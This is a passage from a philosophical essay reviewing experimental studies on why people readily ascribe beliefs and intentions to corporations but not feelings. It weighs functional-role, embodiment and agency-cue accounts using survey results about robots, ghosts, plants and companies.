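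Sytsma and Machery argued that this difference couldn't plausibly come from the functions or behaviour of the robot and the student, because the two behaved alike. But in their earlier paper they had considered the objection that people might assume a human can do things that a robot can't, even when a story describes them identically, and had called it "a fair response". It is a fair response to the Jimmy results too, because the stories match the robot and the student only for one short episode. A reader can suppose that Timmy will dread touching the box again and complain to a friend that evening, and that a relatively simple robot will do neither.

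This would also explain why people were happy to say that Jimmy saw red. Picking out the right box is much of what seeing its colour enables someone to do, so the story shows Jimmy doing it. Reacting to a shock is a much smaller part of what pain does. McLaughlin and Rose have a different explanation, that "sees red" can mean having a visual experience of red or simply detecting that something is red, and the story encourages the second reading. Sytsma and Machery thought that if the phrase were ambiguous in this way, participants would have split roughly evenly. But an ambiguous phrase doesn't produce an even split when the context favours one meaning, as this story seems to do. (Later studies by Fiala, Arico and Nichols and by Sytsma disagree about how willing people are to say that Jimmy sees.)

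### Pleasant and unpleasant states

Sytsma and Machery suggested that ordinary people treat seeing red and feeling pain differently because they connect experience with valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for whoever is in it. Pain has a strong valence, while seeing a red box usually has hardly any.

Sytsma and Machery tested this with anger and smells. Participants mostly denied that Jimmy, a robot, felt anger (average 3.06) and were neutral about whether it smelled banana (3.89). In another study, the averages were 4.11 for smelling banana and 4.15 for vomit, but 5.31 for isoamyl acetate, a chemical that smells of bananas but whose name means nothing to most people. Sytsma and Machery suggested that people find it easier to ascribe an unfamiliar smell to a robot because they don't associate it with pleasure or disgust. However, banana and vomit scored almost the same,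 even though most people would find vomit much more unpleasant. Sytsma has since raised doubts about the valence explanation.

It also doesn't explain the ratings for Acme very well. Vividly imagining a purple square is neither pleasant nor unpleasant for most people, but it was one of the lowest-scoring states in both surveys. The functional-role account explains that low score better.

In *Function and Feeling Machines* (2013), Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan replied to the valence explanation with two experiments on whether people would ascribe experiences of smell and felt emotions to a simple robot. People's answers depended on what they assumed the robot's functions were, not on whether the state was pleasant or unpleasant. Phelan describes people as perfectly willing to ascribe such states to robots when the description brings the relevant functions to mind. On this view, Jimmy scored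 low because of what people thought a simple robot could do, not because they believed robots can't feel.

This result matters to the dispute about groups because it seems to show that people ascribe more feelings to something as they learn more about what it does, as the functional-role account predicts. But it concerns smells and emotions, so it doesn't explain away the 2.54 for pain. Describing functions is also a risky way to test the account, because reading that a robot was built to respond to smells may already suggest to participants that it smells things.

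Pain may be a special case. Reuter describes a study in which 65% of participants agreed that a woman who seemed to feel pain in her ankle might have hallucinated it. Results like this led Reuter and Sytsma to conclude that most people think of pain as something in a part of the body, not as a conscious state. Other researchers argue that people understand "pain" in several ways, depending on the context. If participants had the bodily meaning in mind, they may have denied pain to both Jimmy, a robot, and Acme because neither has flesh to injure. But this can't explain why Jimmy also scored low on anger, which people don't locate in an injured body part.

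In *Analytical Functionalism and Mental State Attribution* (2012), Phelan and Buckwalter made a broader case, using research on robots, cyborgs, corporations and God, and their own experiments about ghosts. They concluded that the best explanation of the results is that ordinary people define mental states by their causal roles. Their argument depends on how well this account handles the hardest cases, such as a robot whose behaviour matches a living creature's far more closely than Jimmy's matched Timmy's.

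### Babies made of silicon

McLaughlin and Rose designed their experiments around such robots. Participants read about Kymoto, an invented Japanese company that made robot babies so teenagers could practise caring for a newborn. The robots had silicon chips instead of neurons, but someone could look after one all day without realising it wasn't human. They cried when pinched, crinkled their noses when a fly landed on them, and turned milk into something that looked and smelled like the contents of a nappy. Kymoto had earlier built equally convincing robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps.

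For each kind, participants considered a robot and its living counterpart. The babies were a robot named Jane-R and a human named Jane. A bee stung each baby, a fly landed on its nose, it lay in the sun, and someone pressed on its arm. Participants rated sentences such as "Jane-R feels a sensation of pain" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), along with similar sentences about itching, warmth and pressure.

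The first experiment had 100 participants, and 81 of them answered all the comprehension questions correctly. They were much more willing to ascribe sensations to the living things than to the robots (F(1, 80) = 249.36, p < .001), and the size of the difference varied with the kind of creature and the sensation. The second experiment, with 170 participants after exclusions, added a short test of whether people resist tempting but wrong answers. Participants who got every question on this test right tended to be even less willing to ascribe feelings to the robots, so the denials don't seem to be careless first reactions.

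McLaughlin and Rose concluded that most people don't think matching behaviour guarantees matching sensations. This doesn't refute the functional-role account, because two things can behave identically with different internal states. McLaughlin and Rose acknowledge this and leave internal organisation for future work. Participants also knew that Kymoto had designed the robots to imitate babies, so they could reasonably think that Jane-R's cry came from a mechanism for sounding like a baby and that nothing inside the robot wanted the stinging to stop.

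The design may also have exaggerated the difference. The same people rated both members of each pair, always starting with the robot, after reading a story that emphasised how different their materials were. Asking about two things that look and act alike but have different insides encourages people to think the insides must matter. In the first experiment, 22% of participants didn't think the story was possible, so they may have had trouble imagining a robot that behaved like a baby.

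The Venus flytraps are harder to explain away. McLaughlin and Rose report that more people ascribed the sensations to a living flytrap than to a robot koala or a robot baby, though they describe this as a trend in their graphs and don't report a separate test of it. A flytrap does far less than a robot baby, and people presumably don't think a plant worries or wants relief. If people were looking for a state that plays pain's role, the robot baby should have seemed the better candidate. The result makes more sense if people give some weight to whether a thing is alive or what it is made of.

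People's own explanations support the same conclusion. When Sytsma asked participants why a simple robot couldn't feel pain, they tended to mention that it was metal, mechanical or not biological. They didn't write that metal things can't do what pain requires, though they might have meant it.

### How concrete can the role be?

Jane-R also creates a problem for the explanation of Acme's low ratings, which relied on people having a concrete role in mind, with smiles, tears and sleepless nights that a company can't have. Jane-R has a face, cries when pinched and behaves outwardly just like a baby in pain, but people still resist saying that it feels pain. A defender of the account can reply that Jane-R lacks the internal part of the role, such as a desire for the pain to stop. But Acme can want things, at least according to the Pittsburgh students, who rated "Acme Corporation wants to change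 its corporate image" 6.1 on average. So the defender would be explaining Acme's low ratings by its missing outward behaviour, but people's resistance in Jane-R's case by missing internal states.

These explanations are consistent, because Lewis's theory of pain includes platitudes about both behaviour and other mental states. But if researchers can choose which platitudes matter after seeing the ratings, the account can explain any result and so predicts nothing.

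Defining a feeling's role very concretely also makes the functional-role account hard to distinguish from the embodiment account. If joy must be able to produce a smile and pain must be able to produce tears, only things with faces can have these feelings. Both accounts would then predict low ratings for every company, however its departments were organised. Block raised a similar problem for functionalism in *Troubles with Functionalism*. If functionalists describe a mind's inputs and outputs in terms of human bodies, they rule out creatures that are built differently. If they describe them very abstractly, someone who controlled a country's economy might be able to arrange its credits and debits to match the pattern of a mind.

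The functional-role account differs from the embodiment account as long as it treats a body as one way of filling a role among others. People already accept some variety in how a role is filled. Sytsma and Machery count a dog's wagging tail among the ordinary signs of joy, even though dogs don't smile as people do. If people can recognise joy in a wagging tail, they might also recognise distress in the way a company reacts to damage, if the reaction does enough of what distress does in an animal. On the embodiment account, no reaction would be enough without the right kind of body.

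To keep the account from becoming empty, researchers could find out what role people think a feeling plays before collecting any ratings. One set of participants could list what usually causes distress and what it makes people and animals do, and another could judge which of these effects are essential. The researchers would then write two stories about companies that suffer the same attack on their computer systems. In one company, the damage interrupts unrelated work, makes every department protect the affected systems, and keeps drawing attention until someone repairs it. In the other, technicians repair the same damage while everyone else works as usual. Neither company has a body, so the embodiment account predicts equally low ratings for distress. The functional-role account predicts a higher distress rating for the disrupted company, but little difference between the companies in ratings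 for "believes that its systems are damaged".

McLaughlin and Rose doubt that a questionnaire could easily explain to people without philosophical training what it means for two things to have the same functional organisation. But participants wouldn't need that explanation for this comparison, because they would only have to notice that the damage affects much more of what one company does.

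## Feelings as needing a body

According to the embodiment account, whether an attacked company could seem distressed depends on what counts as the right kind of body. Phelan, who opposes the account, says in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!* that it requires a biological body.

Knobe (2011), in *Finding the Mind in the Body*, suggests that something about "our faces, our flesh, our biological nature" makes people think that humans have feelings. But a thing can have a face without flesh, like a robot baby, or flesh without a face, like an oyster. The claim that people attribute feelings only to things with bodies therefore has at least four versions. People might require living tissue, a humanlike look, a physical body of any material, or one body that belongs to the thing itself, as an arm belongs to a person. The table applies each version to four test cases.

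| What people might require | Venus flytrap | Robot baby | Ghost | Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| living tissue | yes | no | no | only in its members |
| a humanlike look | no | yes | usually | no |
| some physical body | yes | yes | no | arguably, in its staff and buildings |
| one body of its own | yes | yes | only a ghostly one | no |

Knobe treats the corporation as a good example of a mind without a body, because it has departments and committees instead of a head, torso and limbs. But a large bank contains thousands of living human bodies, including their brains, so lack of living tissue would be an odd reason to deny that it feels pain. It also has physical parts such as branches and vaults.

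A defender could reply that the buildings and the employees' bodies aren't the bank's body, since the bank would survive selling every building and replacing every employee. That seems right, but it changes the complaint to one about lacking a single body, since the bank does have physical parts. So a corporation clearly lacks two things, a humanlike look and a body of its own.

### Why beliefs would be exempt

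All four versions have to explain why people require a body for feelings but not for beliefs. Knobe answers that people work out which things have minds in more than one way. When they consider beliefs and goals, they reason a little like scientists and suppose that unseen states lie behind the behaviour they want to explain. A corporation's behaviour often needs explaining, so people ascribe beliefs to it. Knobe thinks people judge feelings by a different process, which has less to do with predicting behaviour and much more to do with an awareness of the body.

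By itself, this account comes close to just restating the Acme ratings. To explain them, it needs independent evidence that the two processes exist and a reason why the process for feelings should respond to bodies.

The best-known evidence of a division comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner. As Reuter describes the study, over 1,200 people compared pairs of characters, answering questions such as whether a frog or a fetus is more capable of feeling hunger. The characters included humans at different stages of life, a dead person, several animals, a robot and God. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scores that can reproduce most of the differences in a large set of ratings. Two scores were enough:

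> rating of character j for capacity i ≈ aᵢ × agencyⱼ + eᵢ × experienceⱼ

Agency is the capacity to plan and act, and experience is the capacity to feel. The weights aᵢ and eᵢ show how closely a particular capacity, such as hunger or memory, goes with each. Together the two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance in the ratings. (Despite the name, the agency dimension isn't part of the AGENCY model.)

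People rated God high on agency and low on experience, as the embodiment account predicts for a powerful mind without a body. They describe Acme in roughly the same way. But the functional-role account predicts much the same. Hunger makes an animal eat and fear makes it avoid danger, so a being that needs no food and can't be harmed has no use for either. A better test would use a feeling that might serve a purpose for God, such as anger. Scripture often describes God as angry but not as hungry, and a single experience score can't show this difference because it combines the two feelings.

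Later studies also suggest that "experience" covers more than one thing. Weisman and colleagues (2017) had each participant rate a single entity, such as a beetle or a robot, on many mental states. Reuter reports that the states fell into three groups instead of two. The group that the researchers called BODY included hunger, pain and fear. HEART included pride, embarrassment and feeling disrespected, and MIND included seeing, remembering and choosing. Malle (2019) found a similar division. If people sort mental states this way, a missing body might matter a great deal for pain and less for pride. But the researchers chose these labels, and states can go together in people's ratings even if nobody was thinking about bodies.

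People may tie feelings to bodies because they ascribe feelings partly to decide what deserves their concern. Gray and colleagues also asked participants which of two characters it would be more painful to harm. The answers correlated strongly with a character's experience score (r = .85) and only weakly with its agency score (r = .26). Injuries happen to bodies, so people have reason to look for a body when deciding what they might hurt, but not when predicting what a firm will do. People may also see feelings in things because they already care about them. Anthony Jack and Philip Robbins report, in a paper listed in PhilPapers' annotated bibliography *Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, that moral concern and the ascription of experience affect each other.

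### Swapping brains and bodies

In an experiment published in 2010, Huebner replaced the corporation with an invented individual who, as Knobe describes it, behaves exactly like a human being on every psychological test. The individual had a human or robot body, and a human brain or a computer. Each of the 95 participants read about one of the four combinations and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the individual believed something simple, such as that 2 + 2 = 4, and that the individual felt pain.

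| Body and "brain" | Agreed about the belief | Agreed about the pain |
|---|---|---|
| human body, human brain | 16 of 22 (73%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| human body, computer | 14 or 16 of 25 (56% or 64%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| robot body, human brain | 15 of 23 (65%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| robot body, computer | 16 of 25 (64%) | 5 or 6 of 25 (20% or 24%) |

Huebner gave the full counts for pain in the two mixed cases. The other figures were calculated from the chi-square statistics, each of which only one or two sets of whole numbers could have produced. This assumes that agreeing was the most common answer everywhere except for pain in the robot with a computer.

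Participants' ascriptions of belief hardly differed across the four cases (p = .083), but their ascriptions of pain differed a lot (p < .001). They ascribed pain to the ordinary human significantly more than to any of the others. The human with a computer for a brain still looks human and has living tissue everywhere below the skull, yet fewer than half of the participants agreed that he felt pain. They were no more likely to ascribe pain to a human brain in a robot body. A humanlike look or a living brain alone was not enough to bring agreement up to the level for an ordinary person, and agreement was lower still when both were missing.

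The embodiment account also requires the body to matter more for pain than for belief, and Huebner's data don't establish this. The relevant test, the interaction between the type of individual and the type of mental state, wasn't significant (F(3, 91) = 1.93, p = .13). A clear effect on pain and an unclear effect on belief don't prove that the effects differ, because the effect on belief could be real and fairly large. Agreement falls much further for pain (about 60 percentage points from the top of the table to the bottom) than for belief (nine points), but with about 24 people reading each version, the test had little chance of detecting anything except a very large interaction.

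Huebner's other experiment, with 109 participants, replaced pain with feeling happy. Again belief didn't vary detectably (p = .737), happiness did (p = .005), and the interaction wasn't significant (p = .159). This time the robot with a human brain didn't score detectably lower than the ordinary human. For the robot with a computer, the answers about happiness didn't differ detectably from an even split between agreeing, disagreeing and doing neither (p = .409). Participants were therefore divided about that robot's happiness, although Knobe writes that people are unwilling to say that the robot "feels happy when it gets what it wants", and that they ascribe to it exactly the same sorts of states as they do to a corporation.

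Small studies from this period also warrant some caution. A large replication project repeated 40 experimental-philosophy studies published between 2003 and 2015 and got the original result about 70% of the time, according to Mark Phelan's PhilPeople profile.

### Drawing attention to the body

Knobe and the psychologist Kurt Gray tried making people more aware of the body instead of taking it away. They had come across a book of photographs that showed each model clothed on one page and naked on the facing page, in the same pose and with the same expression. With Paul Bloom, Mark Sheskin and Lisa Feldman Barrett, they gave each participant one photograph of a clothed or naked model and asked how the model compared with the average person. Some questions were about planning and self-control, and others about feeling fear or pleasure.

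Participants thought models were less capable of planning and self-control when naked, but more capable of fear and pleasure. Knobe concludes that attention to the body makes people see someone more as an animal, with more feeling and less reason, than as a mere object with less mind of every kind. Gray found the same pattern in other experiments, including ones in which participants judged how attractive someone was or learned the person's blood type.

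This is the most suggestive evidence for the embodiment account because the two effects run in opposite directions. If people attribute more feeling and less planning to something when they pay more attention to its body, they might see something with no body as able to plan but not feel, which is close to what people say about Acme. The result also can't be explained by some people giving higher ratings than others, since that wouldn't raise one kind of rating and lower the other.

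It is hard to generalize from these photographs to corporations, though. Every participant knew that the models had bodies, so the experiments changed how much people thought about a body, not whether there was one. Participants also compared the models with an average person, and someone can think that Erin feels a little more fear than most people without having any view about whether things without bodies feel fear.

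A functionalist could add that a naked person looks cold and exposed, so fear and pleasure would be more useful to that person. This explanation works less well for blood type, which tells people almost nothing about what someone can do or is likely to face. If the effect of blood type holds up, it is hard to explain without supposing that thinking about someone's body makes feelings come to mind.

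### Angry ghosts

A ghost is a useful test because it is an individual with something like a person's thoughts but no flesh. If people think feelings require living tissue, they should hesitate to call a ghost happy or angry. Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan ran five experiments of this kind for a 2014 chapter, *Phenomenal Consciousness Disembodied*. They suspected that the results of earlier studies reflected how participants thought the robots and groups worked rather than what they were made of.

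In their chapter of *Advances in Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Buckwalter and Phelan examined whether people ascribe feelings to disembodied beings in the same way as they do to ordinary humans. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, participants read a short story and answered questions about it. When Buckwalter and Phelan saw that a detail in the story might have biased the answers, they removed it and ran the study again. They later changed the type of disembodied being.

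In *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, participants were willing to ascribe feelings to ghosts and spirits. They ascribed happiness and anger to a ghost no less readily than to his living human counterpart, as long as the ghost had states with the right causes and effects. Buckwalter and Phelan concluded that a biological body isn't central to how people ascribe feelings, and that what a thing's states do matters a good deal.

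These results are about happiness and anger, which are easier to imagine without a body than hunger or physical pain. People might accept that a ghost is angry but deny that it can feel physical pain. Participants may also have been following the convention that ghosts in stories are angry. But they could follow it only if an angry ghost made sense to them, so the results still count against the idea that people think feelings require a body, even if no participant believes in ghosts.

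The best reply for the embodiment account is that people don't really imagine ghosts as bodiless. A ghost in a story usually has a face and arms, and stands somewhere in the room. *Mind-Body Dualism as Applied to Supernatural Agents* uses Sherlock Holmes as an example. Readers rarely picture Holmes on the toilet, and might not know whether he needed to use it if asked, but that doesn't mean they imagine him without a body. Similarly, people who describe the dead as having thoughts and feelings but leave out digestion aren't necessarily imagining a pure mind. Hodge (2008), in *Descartes' Mistake*, also argues that beliefs about the afterlife don't fit the common assumption that people naturally think of mind and body as two separate substances.

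This is a good reply, but it defends only part of the account. An imagined face and arms give a ghost a humanlike look, and perhaps a body of its own, but not living cells, so the ghost still counts against the living-tissue version. And if a humanlike look were what mattered, the robot babies from Kymoto should have done very well, but they didn't.

Unlike a robot baby, a ghost used to be alive. Participants may think of the ghost as the same person as before and assume he still has the feelings he had. That would explain their answers regardless of what ghosts are made of now. It might also help explain why God scored low on experience while ghosts scored high on happiness and anger. A lack of flesh can't explain that difference, because God and ghosts both lack it. A ghost's human past, human shape and human concerns all seem like better explanations, although the two studies used different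 questions and asked about different states.

### Bodies as clues to abilities

Phelan has since criticized the evidence for embodiment more generally. *Attribution functionalism* (2026) presents two further studies to support the claim that the key embodiment experiments don't separate the effect of having a body from the effect of having more abilities. The descriptions that give something a body also imply that it can do more than its counterpart in the comparison condition. If participants then ascribe more feelings to it, either the body or the extra abilities might be responsible.

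Suppose some participants read about a mind in a human body and others read about the same mind in a metal box. Even if the descriptions of its thoughts match word for word, people will assume that the human can flinch, blush, get tired and be comforted by a hug. The experimenter never mentioned these differences, so can't have controlled for them. Huebner's individuals behaved alike on psychological tests, but such tests don't cover everything people expect of a body.

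Phelan argues that, with this error exposed, little compelling evidence remains against a view called extreme attribution functionalism. On this view, information about function is the only thing that *proximally* guides people when they ascribe mental states, feelings included. "Proximally" means at the last step before the judgment. A body can still make a difference earlier on, because people who see flesh will infer that the thing can be injured and will try to protect itself. But the body influences the judgment only through inferences like these. In terms of probability:

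> P(ascribes a feeling | inferred function, body) = P(ascribes a feeling | inferred function)

The embodiment account predicts that learning what a thing is made of will affect whether people say it feels, even if their beliefs about what it can do stay the same. If only those beliefs mattered, learning what it is made of would make no further difference.

This disagreement is clear but hard to test, because researchers would have to measure everything that participants infer about a thing's abilities. If they missed some of these inferences, the effect of the missed ones would look like an effect of the body itself. Controlling for the inferences could also hide a real effect of the body. Someone who already thinks that a robot baby feels pain will probably also expect it to want relief, and in that case the judgment about pain has produced the inference about function.

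The Venus flytraps in McLaughlin and Rose's study are a problem for the extreme view. People tended to attribute feelings to living flytraps more than to robot babies. A difference in abilities can't easily explain this, because the robots had more abilities. Defenders of the view would have to argue that people credit a flytrap with some inner function they think the robot lacks. But the trend needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it.

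Another result is hard for both sides to explain. Sytsma and Snater (2021) asked people to imagine that scientists had scanned them and built an exact physical duplicate of their body, brain included. On a seven-point scale, "The duplicate would feel pain when she is injured" averaged 4.25, and a similar sentence about having dreams averaged 3.98. Reuter points out that the study had no control question about physical attributes, so some participants may have doubted that the copying would work. But if they accepted that it would, they were lukewarm about a duplicate with exactly the right body and, presumably, exactly the right inner workings.

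People may ascribe feelings based mainly on both the right behaviour and a body with the right physical composition. *Do you believe that aliens feel pain?* proposes this, following an idea John Stuart Mill published in 1865, that we ascribe feelings to others because their bodies and actions resemble our own. Aliens are a sensible test case because an alien can be fully alive while being made of something unfamiliar, whereas a robot is usually neither alive nor made of familiar material.

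A mixed view also fits Huebner's results, in which agreement about pain fell with each substitution but never quite reached zero. If people followed a strict rule that only living things feel, agreement should have dropped more abruptly.

### What this leaves for groups

Most versions of the embodiment account fail as strict requirements. Participants were willing to ascribe happiness to an enchanted chair, which has neither living tissue nor a humanlike look. Ghosts are evidence against requiring tissue or any physical body. People without philosophical training also mostly accepted that a simple robot saw red, and Reuter reports that a later study found a similar rating for the statement that it "experienced red". A weaker version still holds, in which living tissue makes people more willing to ascribe feelings, particularly pain and other sensations.

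This weaker claim doesn't explain much about corporations. Acme's members are living people, so the claim can explain the denial of feelings to Acme only if people don't count the members' flesh as Acme's. But then the explanation is that Acme has no body of its own, which is the own-body version. Only that version identifies what is distinctive about groups. The evidence so far doesn't refute it, mostly because it has hardly been tested. Robots, flytraps, ghosts and chairs are all individuals, so comparing them can't show whether being spread over many bodies makes a difference.

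The own-body version is most believable for pain. Reuter's work suggests that people locate a pain in a part of the body, and a company has no body of its own. It's less clear why regret or joy would need a location. Pain scored lowest on the original Acme list, far below being upset about a court ruling, which fits the idea that people mainly require a body for bodily states. But getting depressed and imagining a purple square scored nearly as low as pain, even though people don't feel an imagined square in any part of the body.

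A further difficulty for every version is that people's reluctance changes even when the group's body, or lack of one, stays the same. The gap between groups and individuals was smaller in Hong Kong than in the United States, although companies have no more of a body there. Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier ran four experiments on companies in 2014. According to the PhilPapers summary, participants generally showed the usual reluctance about pain, but senior executives saw more capacity for feeling in companies. So did participants shown Google presented in a humanlike way.

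A defender of this view can say that people imagine a humanlike Google with a body, much as they do a ghost. That is reasonable for Google, but it doesn't explain the answers of the executives, who presumably know better than most people that a company is a collection of offices and contracts. Their answers make more sense if they have seen from the inside how companies react to losses and threats, or if they were thinking of their colleagues.

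The own-body version still deserves a proper test, which wouldn't be hard to design. Participants could read about fifty people who jointly run a deep-sea exploration company. In one story, they do all the company's work through a single large submersible, which they operate together from the shore. In the other, the same people make the same decisions but work through dozens of small probes. In each story, an accident then destroys the same share of the equipment and disrupts the work equally. None of the machines should have a face or move expressively, so that the single vessel doesn't also look more like an animal. If people think a group needs its own body to have feelings, they should find it more natural to say that the company with one vessel was hurt or in distress than to say this of the company with probes. They should find it equally natural to say of either company that it believed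 its equipment was damaged. If the distress ratings are the same for both companies, it would be hard to maintain that people deny feelings to corporations because a corporation's body is in too many pieces.

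## Feelings as triggered by signs of an agent

*The Folk Psychology of Consciousness* (Arico, Fiala and colleagues, 2011) proposed the AGENCY model to explain how people decide what can feel. On this model, when people notice one of a few simple features in a thing, they are automatically inclined to ascribe feelings to it. They don't start from what its states do or what it is made of. A face might be enough by itself to make people ascribe feelings, so the machines in the submersible test should be faceless.

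### From a pair of eyes to a feeling

The process runs in this order:

> eyes, distinctive motion or responsive interaction → the category AGENT → an inclination to ascribe thoughts and feelings → a judgment, unless reflection blocks it

In *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, a master's thesis that applies the model to philosophy, Adleberg (2013) imagines a potted plant scooting towards a watering can. People who saw this would tend to categorise the plant as an AGENT and then have a sense that it was conscious. A moment later they would probably remember that plants have no minds, and look underneath for a motor. The categorisation and the sense that the plant was conscious come from the low road, which is fast and automatic. Remembering that plants have no minds belongs to the high road, which is slow and deliberate and can draw on anything the person knows.

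AGENT is a technical term for something that seems able to respond to its surroundings and cause its own actions. It doesn't have to reason carefully or know right from wrong, so a spider qualifies. The model is therefore compatible with the survey in which people rated agency and experience separately. Frogs scored low on agency in that survey because the questions were about capacities like planning and self-control, but a frog is still an AGENT because it has eyes and hops away when someone approaches.

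A person who categorises something as an AGENT is typically inclined to ascribe conscious states to it. A quick, automatic inclination to do so typically arises only if the person has categorised the thing as an AGENT. Both claims are about inclinations, and people may say something different once they have thought about it.

### Moving shapes and one-year-olds

The best-known evidence for such a category comes from a short film that the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel used in 1944, in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a box. Adleberg reports that 33 of the 34 viewers who wrote down what happened freely described the shapes as agents. The other viewer used geometric terms until near the end, then called the large triangle "he" when it was back inside the rectangle. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* prints the description: "He moves rapidly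 within, and, finding no opening, breaks through the sides."

Shapes that glide in a straight line at a constant speed don't tend to prompt talk of minds. *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality* reports that a moving shape also looked less alive when hitting a paddle seemed to explain its path. Observers apparently respond more to motion that seems to come from the thing itself than to motion with another visible cause.

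*The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*, a book chapter that shares its title with the 2011 paper by Arico, Fiala and colleagues, discusses Mill's idea that people infer others' feelings by analogy with their own. It also discusses studies of infants, who are unlikely to reason this way. Susan Johnson, Virginia Slaughter and Susan Carey showed 12-month-olds an unfamiliar object, varying whether it had a face and whether it responded to the infant. When the object turned, infants tended to look the same way if it had a face or had responded to them. Shimizu and Johnson later found that infants of the same age treated a strange green object as pursuing a goal if it had first interacted with an adult, but not if it had moved in a matched but apparently random way. According to *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*, 12-month-olds studied by Gergely and Csibra ascribed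 intentions even to dots that moved in a "rational manner".

Responsive interaction is a more complicated cue than a pair of eyes. In *Contingency Is Not Enough*, Beier and Carey (2013) had infants and adults watch a new object respond to an experimenter. The experimenter's own behaviour mattered as well as the pattern of responses, so people seem to rely partly on whether the exchange looks social.

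This evidence supports the first half of the model much better than the second. The infants followed turns and expected goals, and Heider and Simmel's viewers described intentions, desires and beliefs. No one tested whether the infants thought the green object could be hurt. People might be able to spot things with goals quickly but have no equally quick way of spotting things with feelings. If so, the model is wrong about the step that matters most for Acme.

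PsyPost's *The presence of eyes affects perception of mind in robots* describes experiments in which eyes made robots seem to have more of a mind and strengthened people's automatic associations between robots and emotional experience. Removing the eyes weakened those associations most in people with a strong interest in new technology.

### Two seconds to answer

Arico and colleagues used a timed task to test the step from classing something as an AGENT to attributing feelings to it. Each of the task's 120 items paired an entity with a property, and participants had two seconds to accept or reject the pairing. The entities were mammals, birds, insects, plants, artefacts, vehicles, inanimate natural objects and moving natural objects. The properties were "feels anger", "feels happy", "feels pain", "feels pride", "hunts", "is a living thing", "made of metal" and "is colored white".

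The main analysis pooled anger, happiness and pain as simple conscious states and compared four of the eight kinds of entity. The table takes its acceptance rates from Adleberg and gives the reaction-time result as reported in Björnsson and Shepherd's *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (2020).

| Kind of entity | Typically shows the cues | Accepted pain, happiness or anger | Denials |
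|---|---|---|---|
| insects | yes | 70% of trials | slower |
| plants | no | 10% | slower |
| vehicles | no | 6% | faster |
| moving natural objects | no | 6% | faster |

Participants ascribed feelings to insects on most trials and hardly ever to the other three categories, which included vehicles and moving natural objects. So people weren't responding to just any kind of motion.

Arico and colleagues also counted slow denials as evidence of an inclination to attribute feelings. Someone with no inclination to say that a truck feels pain can reject the item at once. But someone who is first inclined to say that an ant feels pain, yet believes that insects feel nothing, has to resolve the conflict before answering "no", and that takes time.

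But the results for plants don't fit this account. Plants have no eyes, don't visibly move about and don't respond to people, so participants should have rejected plant pain as fast as truck pain, yet they were slower. Something other than the AGENT category can evidently slow a denial, and the obvious candidate is that plants are alive. If so, being alive could also slow denials for insects, and the reaction times would not be good evidence of an AGENT response. They fit at least as well with the weak version of the embodiment account, on which living tissue makes people more willing to ascribe feelings.

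The 70% for insects doesn't favor the AGENCY model over the other accounts either. Insects have bodies of their own, and they flee and struggle when something harms them, so the embodiment and functional-role accounts also predict a high rate. Many people may also be reporting a long-held belief that insects feel pain, which they can do in two seconds. Participants didn't see an insect move or respond to them, so they had to rely on what they already knew about ants and trucks. The robot experiments are a better test of the cue because they vary the eyes themselves.

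### A company that triggers nothing

None of the eight kinds of entity was a group, so applying the model to Acme is an extrapolation. A corporation has no eyes and does not visibly move. Whether it interacts responsively is less clear, because companies answer complaints and match each other's prices. *The social brain*, a review of research on how people understand one another, notes that people easily credit even a shapeless object with intentions if it appears to move in response to what they do or say. But a customer who receives a reply from Acme probably pictures somebody in an office writing it, so we can assume that the company itself does not trigger an attribution of feelings.

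If a company doesn't trigger the low road, it doesn't follow that people will deny it feelings. A visitor who knows that a patient had surgery that morning can conclude that the patient is in pain, even if he is lying still with his eyes closed. When the low road produces no inclination to attribute feelings, people decide by reflection, and the AGENCY model includes no theory of how they reflect on companies. A defender of the model could reply that people deny feelings by default. They reject the idea that a wardrobe is in pain without weighing any evidence, because nothing supports it, and a sentence that nothing supports sounds weird.

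This is plausible for pain, but the same default ought to apply to intentions. The AGENT category inclines people to attribute thoughts and feelings together, so it shouldn't incline them to attribute either to a company that doesn't trigger it. Yet people find it natural to say that Acme intends to release a product. If the low road contributes nothing in Acme's case, then people must be using reflection both when they attribute intentions to Acme and when they deny it feelings. The difference would then arise entirely in reflection, which is the part of the process that the model describes least.

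God raises the same difficulty. In the survey of agency and experience, people rated God high on planning and low on feeling. Adleberg suggests that the survey's description of a creator and source of knowledge contained no AGENT cues, and that a film of a God character moving and responding might lead people to ascribe experience as well. That may be right, but people still gave God high ratings for planning after reading a description without those cues, so something else must have produced those ratings.

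In *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, Malle (2010) also thinks people have a quick way of recognising intentional action and a slower, more careful one, though these may be a single process that works differently under different conditions. When they use the slower one, people look for five things: a desire for some outcome, a belief that the action will bring it about, an intention to act, the skill to do it, and awareness of doing it. A company can provide evidence of most of these without having a face. It announces what it wants and how it expects to get it, and its past products show what it can do.

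So people have a practised way of working out what a company is trying to do, and they can use it without attributing pain or joy to the company. (Awareness is less clear, since it may or may not involve a feel.) This explains the Acme ratings fairly well. It is also close to the functional-role account, because on the slow high road people check how a state fits with other states and with action. The more the high road explains about how people judge groups, the less eyes and motion add to the explanation.

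Another way to defend the model keeps the low road central. Fiala, Arico and Nichols (2012), in *On the Psychological Origins of Dualism*, use a two-road model to help explain why a physical account of the brain always seems to leave consciousness out. A description of neurons lacks signs of an agent, such as eyes or chasing. It may persuade a reader that a brain is in pain, but it doesn't produce the gut sense that a wincing face does. "Acme is in pain" might seem hollow for the same reason. "Acme believes its profits will rise" might not need that gut sense, because people use it mainly to predict what Acme will do.

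The timed task can't test this suggestion, because it had no item about believing or wanting. A version that added such items and included companies and people could test it. If the low road doesn't respond to companies, participants should deny pain to a company as fast as they deny it to a truck. They should also take longer to accept that a company wants something than that a person does, since the low road would speed up the response only for the person.

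### Groups that move like agents

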